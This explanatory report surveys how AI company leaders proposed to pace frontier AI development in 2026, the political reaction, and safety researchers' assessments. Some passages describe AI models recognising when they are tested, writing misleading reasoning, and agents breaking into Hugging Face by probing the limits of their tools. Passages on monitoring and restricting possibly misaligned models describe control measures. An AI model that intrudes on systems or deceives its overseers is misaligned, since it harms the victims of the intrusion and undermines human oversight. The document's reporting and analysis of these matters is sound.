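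OpenAI's second idea was to have AI do the safety research. The Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in 2024, had planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, and then use large amounts of computing power to run many of them. The plan had three stages:

- Train the researcher with help from other AI systems, which would evaluate work too difficult for people to check.
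- Search its behaviour and its internal workings for signs of trouble.
- Deliberately train some misaligned models, to see whether the team's methods caught them.

The team no longer exists, but AI companies still plan to use AI to accelerate safety research, according to Lifland, who finds their plans vague. This approach complicates any slowdown, because a model that can do alignment research can probably also help build a more capable model. With its 14-day rule, Anthropic tries to separate the two uses by restricting what staff may use the model for.

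### OpenAI's turn towards pacing

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for voluntary slowdowns in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published shortly before Amodei's. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He expected and hoped that slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Amodei cites *An Alien Mind* to support his claim that recursive self-improvement is starting across the industry.

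Altman endorsed pacing within hours of Amodei's September essay. He backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He feared that people would lose control of powerful systems, and that a few organisations would end up with too much of the power AI confers. In November he told the New York Times that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) adds that he and Greg Brockman agreed that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", but differed on the risks and safeguards.

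On 30 November, hours after Amodei's Part 2, Altman and Brockman published a joint plan for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*. It starts from the belief that AI should give people as much power over their own lives as possible and leave them in control. Altman and Brockman treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. They argue that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries need the most capable systems for their security. Their case for OpenAI being at the frontier therefore relies less than Anthropic's on the claim that the company is more careful than its rivals.

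The leaders propose two principles. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the first as "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the second, each limit would stay in place until companies had shown that their safeguards were good enough for the next level of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the leaders want AI developers to agree on the limits among themselves.

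Such a scheme needs a way to measure capability, and the essay refers to perplexity, which usually means how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text. If the model assigned the probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the N words that came next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gave the correct word a one-in-ten chance would have a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. To set a limit relative to people, the companies would presumably have to score people on the same scale.

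Parekh compared the two November essays and found a large difference over enforcement. Amodei wants Congress to act and wants an agency that can stop a training run. Altman and Brockman give the government no role and propose neither a waiting period nor an enforcer.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a different promise to stop. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

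### Demis Hassabis: a scientific route

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. His model for this is AlphaFold, the system behind his Nobel Prize, for which researchers chose an important scientific problem, built AI to solve it, and shared the results. He told the Guardian in 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold.

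The two main dangers he usually names are people using AI to do harm and AI systems escaping human control as they become more autonomous. He has proposed an international research centre for the last steps towards AGI, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. A second body, like the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

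Google DeepMind's technical plan is more detailed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which its researchers published in April 2025, concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It proposes two defences against misalignment. The researchers first try to train a model to behave well, using AI to help people judge work that is hard to check. In case this fails, they also monitor the model's actions and restrict its access, as they would for an employee who might be working against the company. The plan assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grow, so that researchers can test their methods on each generation before the next arrives.

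Hassabis justifies working at the frontier mainly by what advanced AI could do for science and medicine. He has been open to slowing down if others do too. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, cites his remark that a slightly slower pace might be better for society. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. He also backed Amodei's September proposal. But Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, so his views may not determine what the company does. On 29 November, one day before Amodei asked for a speed limit, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

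### The regulation plans of summer 2026

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within five weeks in June and July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on most of the design. All three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies met them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They thought the United States should lead, emphasised near-term national security threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposed regulating only the most powerful models.

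They disagreed about how much power Washington should hold. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release outright. He set out the details in June, in an essay accompanied by a legislative proposal from Anthropic. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if someone designs or operates them badly. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Models that used more than a certain amount of computing power would go through testing for four risks:

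- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated research that could accelerate the other three

The government could block or reverse a release only over these four risks, with protections against political favouritism. Amodei was more flexible about who does the testing than the comparison suggests. The testers could be a government agency or several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

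He argued that evidence from the previous few months justified going beyond transparency rules. In 2023 and 2024, he said, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws, had convinced him that the risks had arrived. He warned that AI might later become more like nuclear weapons material than like aircraft, and would then need stricter rules. His November principles move in that direction by letting the government block a training run as well as a release.

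### Musk, Suleyman and Zuckerberg

Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and announced xAI, now SpaceXAI, less than four months later. He said at the launch that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. He fears an AI that its makers have trained to lie, including for the sake of political correctness. He proposes an AI that seeks the truth above all and tries to understand the universe. He has argued that such a system would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. Musk has not set a condition for stopping, although he responded favourably to Amodei's pacing proposal, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

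Mustafa Suleyman set out Microsoft's approach in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025. His main worry is containment, or how to keep control of a system that is more intelligent than people and keeps improving. He proposes building AI with superhuman ability in particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, while limiting its autonomy. Microsoft needed its own frontier models partly to depend less on OpenAI, and a new agreement between the companies had just freed it to pursue AGI independently. In December 2025 Suleyman said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control.

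Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, is mostly about who benefits. He contrasts Meta with companies that, he says, want to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on a share of the output. Meta would instead give everyone a superintelligent assistant to pursue their own goals. On this account, Meta's presence at the frontier is a counterweight to those companies. He mentions "novel safety concerns" only briefly, and says Meta will have to be careful about which models it publishes for anyone to download. A year earlier he had argued that open publication makes AI safer because more people can examine the models. Meta's safety framework contains its stopping rule, which applies to models at the critical risk level.

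### Chinese leaders

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has explained his aims mainly in interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves. In 2024 he told Waves that his goal was AGI, and that China could not follow others' inventions forever and had to contribute its own. He also defended publishing models openly because he thought any advantage from secrecy would be temporary. He has thus described a plan for research and China's place in it, but through 2025 he had not published a comparable account of the dangers or of what would make DeepSeek stop.

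Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described a three-stage route to superintelligence at a company conference in September 2025. AI would first learn from people, then assist them by acting on its own, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. Amodei, by contrast, wants a law to slow AI's self-improvement.

### The four answers compared

| Leader | What is the main danger? | What will reduce it? | Why must this company be at the frontier? | What would make it stop? |
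|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Recursive self-improvement that outruns human control; misuse; authoritarian states getting ahead | Race to the top; embedded evaluators; a waiting period; capability thresholds in law | A safety-focused leader pulls rivals up; others would build AI anyway | Coming to believe that nobody can build AI safely |
| Altman (OpenAI) | People losing control of AI; concentrated power | Gradual release; automated safety research; shared limits that rise as safeguards improve | Competition spreads power; early, gradual progress gives society time to adapt | Reaching a capability threshold without sufficient safeguards; under the 2018 charter, a safe rival close to AGI |
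| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Harmful use; autonomous systems escaping control | Scientific testing; outside testing before release; international research and inspection | Benefits for science and medicine | A pause that every other company and country joined |
| Musk (SpaceXAI) | AI that its makers train to lie | AI that seeks the truth and is curious about people | A pause is unrealistic, so he prefers to take part | Not stated |
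| Suleyman (Microsoft) | Superintelligence that nobody can contain | Specialised systems with limited autonomy | Less dependence on OpenAI | A system that might run away from human control |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | Central control of superintelligence that replaces people's work | A personal assistant for everyone; care over which models to publish | A counterweight to companies that want to automate all work | A model at the critical level in Meta's framework |
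| Liang (DeepSeek) | Not stated | Not stated | China should contribute original research | Not stated |
| Wu (Alibaba) | Not stated in his 2025 roadmap | Not stated in his 2025 roadmap | To reach superintelligence | Not stated in his 2025 roadmap |

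## How do the leaders describe AI to the public, and to what effect?

Most people learn what these executives think from headlines, clips of hearings or posts on X rather than from their published plans. Since 2023, the executives have shifted their public emphasis from extinction risk to competition and abundance, then back to danger, though not all of them made each shift.

### From extinction to abundance and back

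In May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's launch, President Biden called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to "underscore their responsibility" (White House, 2023). On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two weeks later he, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which said reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July Amodei warned senators that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks.

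By the time Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, and a strong model from DeepSeek had persuaded many officials in Washington that China was close behind. Altman told the senators that making companies get government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. A month later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Amodei also talked about competition with China, but he kept warning of harm from AI. In May 2025 he told Axios that it could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

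Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, found its remedies more valuable than its warnings. By mid-July Altman and Hassabis had joined Amodei in calling for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this the first time the three had agreed in writing on both the diagnosis and the broad remedy. On 29 July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

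The companies were also making a different case that month. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) records that on 24 July Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed four days later, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called the change "whiplash". A company can consistently want both open models and the option of slowing down, but published weights can't be recalled, so pursuing open models makes it harder to slow down.

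### The endorsements of 12 September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation had put human extinction in the headlines that week, and the midterm elections were about seven weeks away. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the day's statements, in US Eastern Time:

- **10 a.m.** Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- **11 a.m.** Musk quoted it on X and wrote, "Dario is right."
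- **12:30 p.m.** Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier."
- **7 p.m.** Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

Berkowitz found Musk's post the most surprising because Musk had stayed out of the industry's recent appeals, although he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Musk wrote only three words and made no commitment. Altman went furthest, promising to follow Anthropic in allowing embedded evaluators. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The exemption matters because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

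Early coverage made the proposal sound more drastic than it was. That afternoon, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that three chief executives wanted a global slowdown, but Amodei had written that progress "will still seem fast".

### Sacks, Trump and Congress

The first serious challenge came late that night from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season "psyop". Sacks had been arguing with Amodei since at least August, when, according to Fortune (2026), he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers.

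Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took a similar position on Sunday. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes his objection that the companies "all have very different ideas on what the guardrails should be". He had a point, because the four leaders had endorsed a direction but no specific bill. Johnson added that the companies could halt their work at any time. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, wanted Congress to act and cited the chief executives' statements in support.

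On Monday Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Trump also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference, and told the crowd over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Shares slipped that morning as investors considered a slower build-out of data centres.

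Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's suspicion that the companies sought rules because they would profit from them.

Congress passed nothing on AI safety that month, though its members made many proposals. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until safeguards had passed. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, which Solender (2026) called a rare bipartisan moment in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By 28 September, the only measure with a plausible chance of passing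 before the elections concerned the electricity costs of AI, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

The next day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Companies would have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he thought the bill put too much authority in the board and the Commerce Department and ignored the growing patchwork of state laws. He said he was working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic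 risks.

While Warner's bill was failing, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and other executives were having lunch with Trump at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump replied "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves.

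The text made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, and said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Amodei had asked for government help to slow the whole field, and seventeen days later he had a legally unenforceable promise from his competitors. Altman's and Amodei's warnings in 2023 had also led to voluntary commitments.

### What the suspicions predict

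Many critics think the warnings serve the companies, but they disagree about how. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hype: a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one | Warnings start when there is something to sell, grow before share sales and cost the company little |
| Regulatory capture: rules will hold back competitors | Leaders support rules that hurt rivals more than themselves |
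| Distraction: future disasters are more comfortable to discuss than present harms | Leaders prefer the distant danger, and their audience worries less about the near one |
| Sincere fear | Warnings predate the money, lead to real sacrifices and stay the same for every audience |

### Is it hype?

Several AI leaders warned about the technology years before they had chatbots to advertise. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while a researcher at Google. But fear was already useful to OpenAI's founders, who raised money and recruited scientists by promising a safer alternative to Google.

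Some of the companies' caution has also slowed their own work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had twice paused training and that Anthropic had paused some of its own by 2 September. Both were responding to security incidents, which would have embarrassed any management, sincere or not. Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model's pretraining is better evidence of sincerity because, according to Amodei, no incident forced it.

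Talking about danger can also backfire, because a government is likely to believe a company that calls its own models unusually dangerous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models, four days after it launched one of them, Fable. Fortune (2026) traced the controls to a call in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Officials were already worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system. Anthropic's warnings did not cause the controls by themselves.

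Kahn (2025) reported that Anthropic's safety-first approach had won over large businesses. Those customers presumably want a reliable model that does not leak their data, and a prediction that AI agents might take over the internet does not suggest they will get one. A reputation for candour about risk may still reassure them.

Amodei published his essay while Anthropic was preparing to go public, as the hype theory would predict. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and analysts told the Associated Press the companies had used Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Altman, however, postponed OpenAI's listing until 2027 at the earliest. He said in a Fortune interview, released the same day as Amodei's essay, that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better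 as a private company. An executive exaggerating the danger to raise the share price would have had little reason to delay selling the shares.

On jobs, by contrast, Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* reported in June that Altman and Amodei had retreated from their predictions of mass unemployment, and that market analysts had connected the change with the planned listings. Amodei now argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can expand. Leaders preparing to sell shares might well soften the warning that most upsets customers and voters. But Amodei's September essay still listed "serious economic disruption" among the main risks.

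### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out, which is one answer to Trump's question. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of regulatory capture, saying their "massive corporate lobbying" would leave a few companies in control of AI. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta was giving its models away and strict rules could have stopped it from doing so.

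OpenAI's lobbying record fits a simpler kind of self-interest than regulatory capture, since the company tended to favour regulation in general but resist specific proposals. A month after Altman asked senators for licensing, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category in the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. A company trying to capture regulation would probably welcome rules that only a rich company could afford to follow.

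By September 2026, OpenAI's position had changed. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators' draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. Overriding those laws would make compliance simpler for a company that operates nationally and free it from stricter state rules, so OpenAI's support doesn't show whether it wanted the safety requirements, the override, or both.

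Anthropic has been more consistent. After SB 1047 was amended, the company wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and the following year it endorsed SB 53, California's transparency law. Both bills applied mainly to the largest developers, including Anthropic, and left small companies alone. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out to the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years. Amodei's other demands fit the capture theory better. On 27 July he called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the output of another's. These controls would certainly make it harder to catch up with Anthropic, though they might well make the world safer too.

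Smaller developers had a more specific complaint in August, when the government agreed a voluntary framework for frontier models with the largest companies but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were unhappy. A small company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, while its biggest competitors helped to discuss them. But the government, not the companies, kept the document private.

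An executive can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and still benefit from regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, describing chief executives who might profit from regulation as the bootleggers. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular rule would reduce the danger, even if Amodei's company gained from it, than to ask whether he means what he says.

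Sacks's challenge is a weak test for a similar reason. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day waiting period, although no law required it to, and this meets at least part of the challenge. But a company seeking favourable rules might do the same if the delay was short enough to do its business little harm.

### What different audiences hear

Anthropic was also raising money in spring 2023. In a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch, it told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amodei's public theory is that a leading company raises its competitors' standards. Both claims can be true, but an investor who believed the pitch was paying for the kind of decisive lead that makes a race dangerous.

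OpenAI was blunter with its investors. In a notice about its for-profit arm, it advised them to view their investment in the spirit of a donation, and added that it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning was also an extraordinary claim about the company's product.

Companies describe AI more soberly in their securities filings than their leaders do elsewhere. Hassabis signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Alphabet warned in its next annual report, in early 2024, that unintended uses of its AI could affect human rights, privacy and employment, and it listed the consequences as lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and damage to the brand. Meta cautioned in its January 2025 report that AI might not improve its products or benefit its business. Six months later, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight".

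The law explains much of the difference. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so lawyers list nearly everything that might hurt the share price, and they write about harm to the company rather than to humanity. This makes an alarming sentence in a filing weak evidence that executives are worried. Zuckerberg's case is more telling because the public got a confident version while investors, who could sue, got a doubtful one.

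The essays also show a gap between what leaders say and what they decide. Umoh (2026) pointed out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposed in September depended on the whole industry, not on Anthropic alone. At some point, she wrote, "a warning has to lead to a decision" about what the company will do differently.

### Do the warnings change public opinion?

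Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers. Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a related claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its current harms, such as bias, or about its benefits.

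Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against the distraction theory as an account of what individuals think. But Shoker's complaint was partly about which subjects get discussed, and this kind of experiment can't measure how journalists and legislators divide their time.

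Rethink Priorities, a research group, polled about 2,400 American adults within days of the extinction statement's release in 2023, and 59% supported it. The poll could not show whether the famous signatories had persuaded anyone, and Hoes and Gilardi compared messages rather than speakers. A warning from Altman might persuade people more because he has seen the unreleased models, or less because he will eventually sell them. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same warning under different names. Polls from the autumn of 2026 can't isolate the speaker's effect either, because the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's reply all reached the public within about two months.

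## Would the leaders' plans work, according to safety researchers?

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says that developing advanced AI safely takes three abilities: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding capabilities back when safety requires it. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis promise some of each. Many of their critics doubt that any company can yet do the first two well enough, so they ask for much more restraint.

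### How hard is alignment?

Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment, the view that a company can reduce the danger to an acceptable level by doing its work well and showing moderate caution. He grants that it fits today's models fairly well, because ordinary safeguards solve most of the problems they cause. But he complains that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it, and he considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". His verdict on the company therefore depends on how hard the problem is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic looks great if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if they are well beyond that reach.

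The incidents of 2026 give each side some evidence. Anthropic's models reached outside systems because staff had mistakenly left them with internet access, and better operations would have prevented that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face partly because training had reinforced their habit of probing the limits of their tools, which is harder to fix. The worst cases for Amodei's theory are models that recognise when they are being tested, or that write misleading reasoning, because a company then can't easily tell whether a fix has worked.

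OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's plans rest on similar assumptions. Altman's plan to release models gradually works only if early mistakes are small enough to learn from. It also requires OpenAI to keep releasing its strongest models, and by late November many of its employees doubted it could do so safely. DeepMind's technical plan relies on fairly smooth progress. But AI self-improvement, which the company already credits for better Gemini models, could leave researchers too little time to test their methods on each generation.

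In its July 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute gave no company higher than a D for its planning against existential risk. The leaders published their 2026 plans after that, but those plans mostly cover slowing down and testing, with little on how to align a superintelligence.

*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 post critical of Anthropic, puts a 15% chance on alignment requiring a pause of ten years or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this question was decisive but put the chance at about 5%. The critic admitted that at 5% it would be hard to say whether that danger outweighed the danger of people misusing AI. Whether someone supports or opposes Anthropic's strategy may therefore depend on a difference of ten percentage points, which no experiment can currently settle.

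### How long would a slowdown have to last?

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work, but Eli Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Lifland would like the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume only if the talks fail.

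Some people who worry about the speed of AI don't want a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He prefers to adjust the speed according to how well institutions cope, but says the trouble with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks worries about stopping too much are badly out of proportion. She thinks the stakes of overregulating AI are tiny compared with those of underregulating it, and that society would be very unlikely to forget to start again.

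Her argument is strong against people who mainly fear losing the economic benefits, but weaker against Leicht, because a restart under worse conditions, such as with China ahead, could also end in catastrophe. To answer him, she would have to show that a pause leaves the world better prepared, which depends on how people use the time.

### What the waiting periods would buy

The AI Futures Project has modelled Amodei's measures. Lifland published the results on 1 December 2026, the day after Amodei's essay. The table also includes the group's alternative, a limit on the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable.

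| Measure | Median delay in the model |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and about 4 weeks respectively |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |
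| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

The model represents a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Under a waiting period, the company always does that research with slightly older AI systems. This slows the research only a little while people still do much of the work, and slows it more as AI systems take over. That is probably why the delay roughly doubles between the first milestone and the second.

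Lifland generously assumed that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model. Anthropic's rule covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely trigger it. The figures are also medians of very wide distributions. If only one company waits, its rivals could still reach the milestone on their original schedule.

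The training delay has by far the smallest effect in the model, although it made headlines, including *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and find better training methods, which will benefit the run that starts in January. The main loss is that the new AI model arrives late as a research assistant. If it would make research 5% faster than the current one does, having it 42 days late would set research back by about two days (42 × 0.05 = 2.1). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

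Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". He may be right about the commercial cost, since a rival could launch a better product in that time. The six weeks may also improve safety in a way that the length of the delay doesn't capture, because Anthropic wanted the time partly to stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

Some readers doubted the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a deception would be egregious and that an insider would probably expose it. A third pointed to measures that would require a greater sacrifice, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by comparing the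 company's earlier training schedule with the new one.

The 14-day rule has drawn more scorn. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. On his optimistic assumption that Claude needs six more generations to reach the dangerous level after self-improvement takes off, 14 days for each generation would add up to a delay of at most 84 days. Lifland's estimate is lower still because research continues with the previous model during each waiting period. However, Lifland calls the rule "non-negligible" and values it as practice for a longer one.

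### Capping computing power instead

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap in the last row of the table. In its example, a hypothetical company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Under a cap, the company would move most of the 64% to serving customers and safety research. It could keep earning money, which makes the policy easier to accept than a pause.

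A formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of the effect. In it, software progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power available for research. If the example company cut its share from 64% to 15% and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52%, of its earlier speed. The true fall would be larger, because AIs doing research also run on those chips.

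In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the same formula to argue for restricting computing power. METR had attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive also has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If Anthropic did so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, and limiting chips would slow research more than METR's figure implies.

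A cap depends on accurate accounting. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, classify it as capabilities or other work, and publish the totals after an outside audit. They concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors would face the same difficulty with Amodei's plan. A company could obey a waiting period on the computers that auditors watch and break it on others, so auditors need to know where all the computing power goes.

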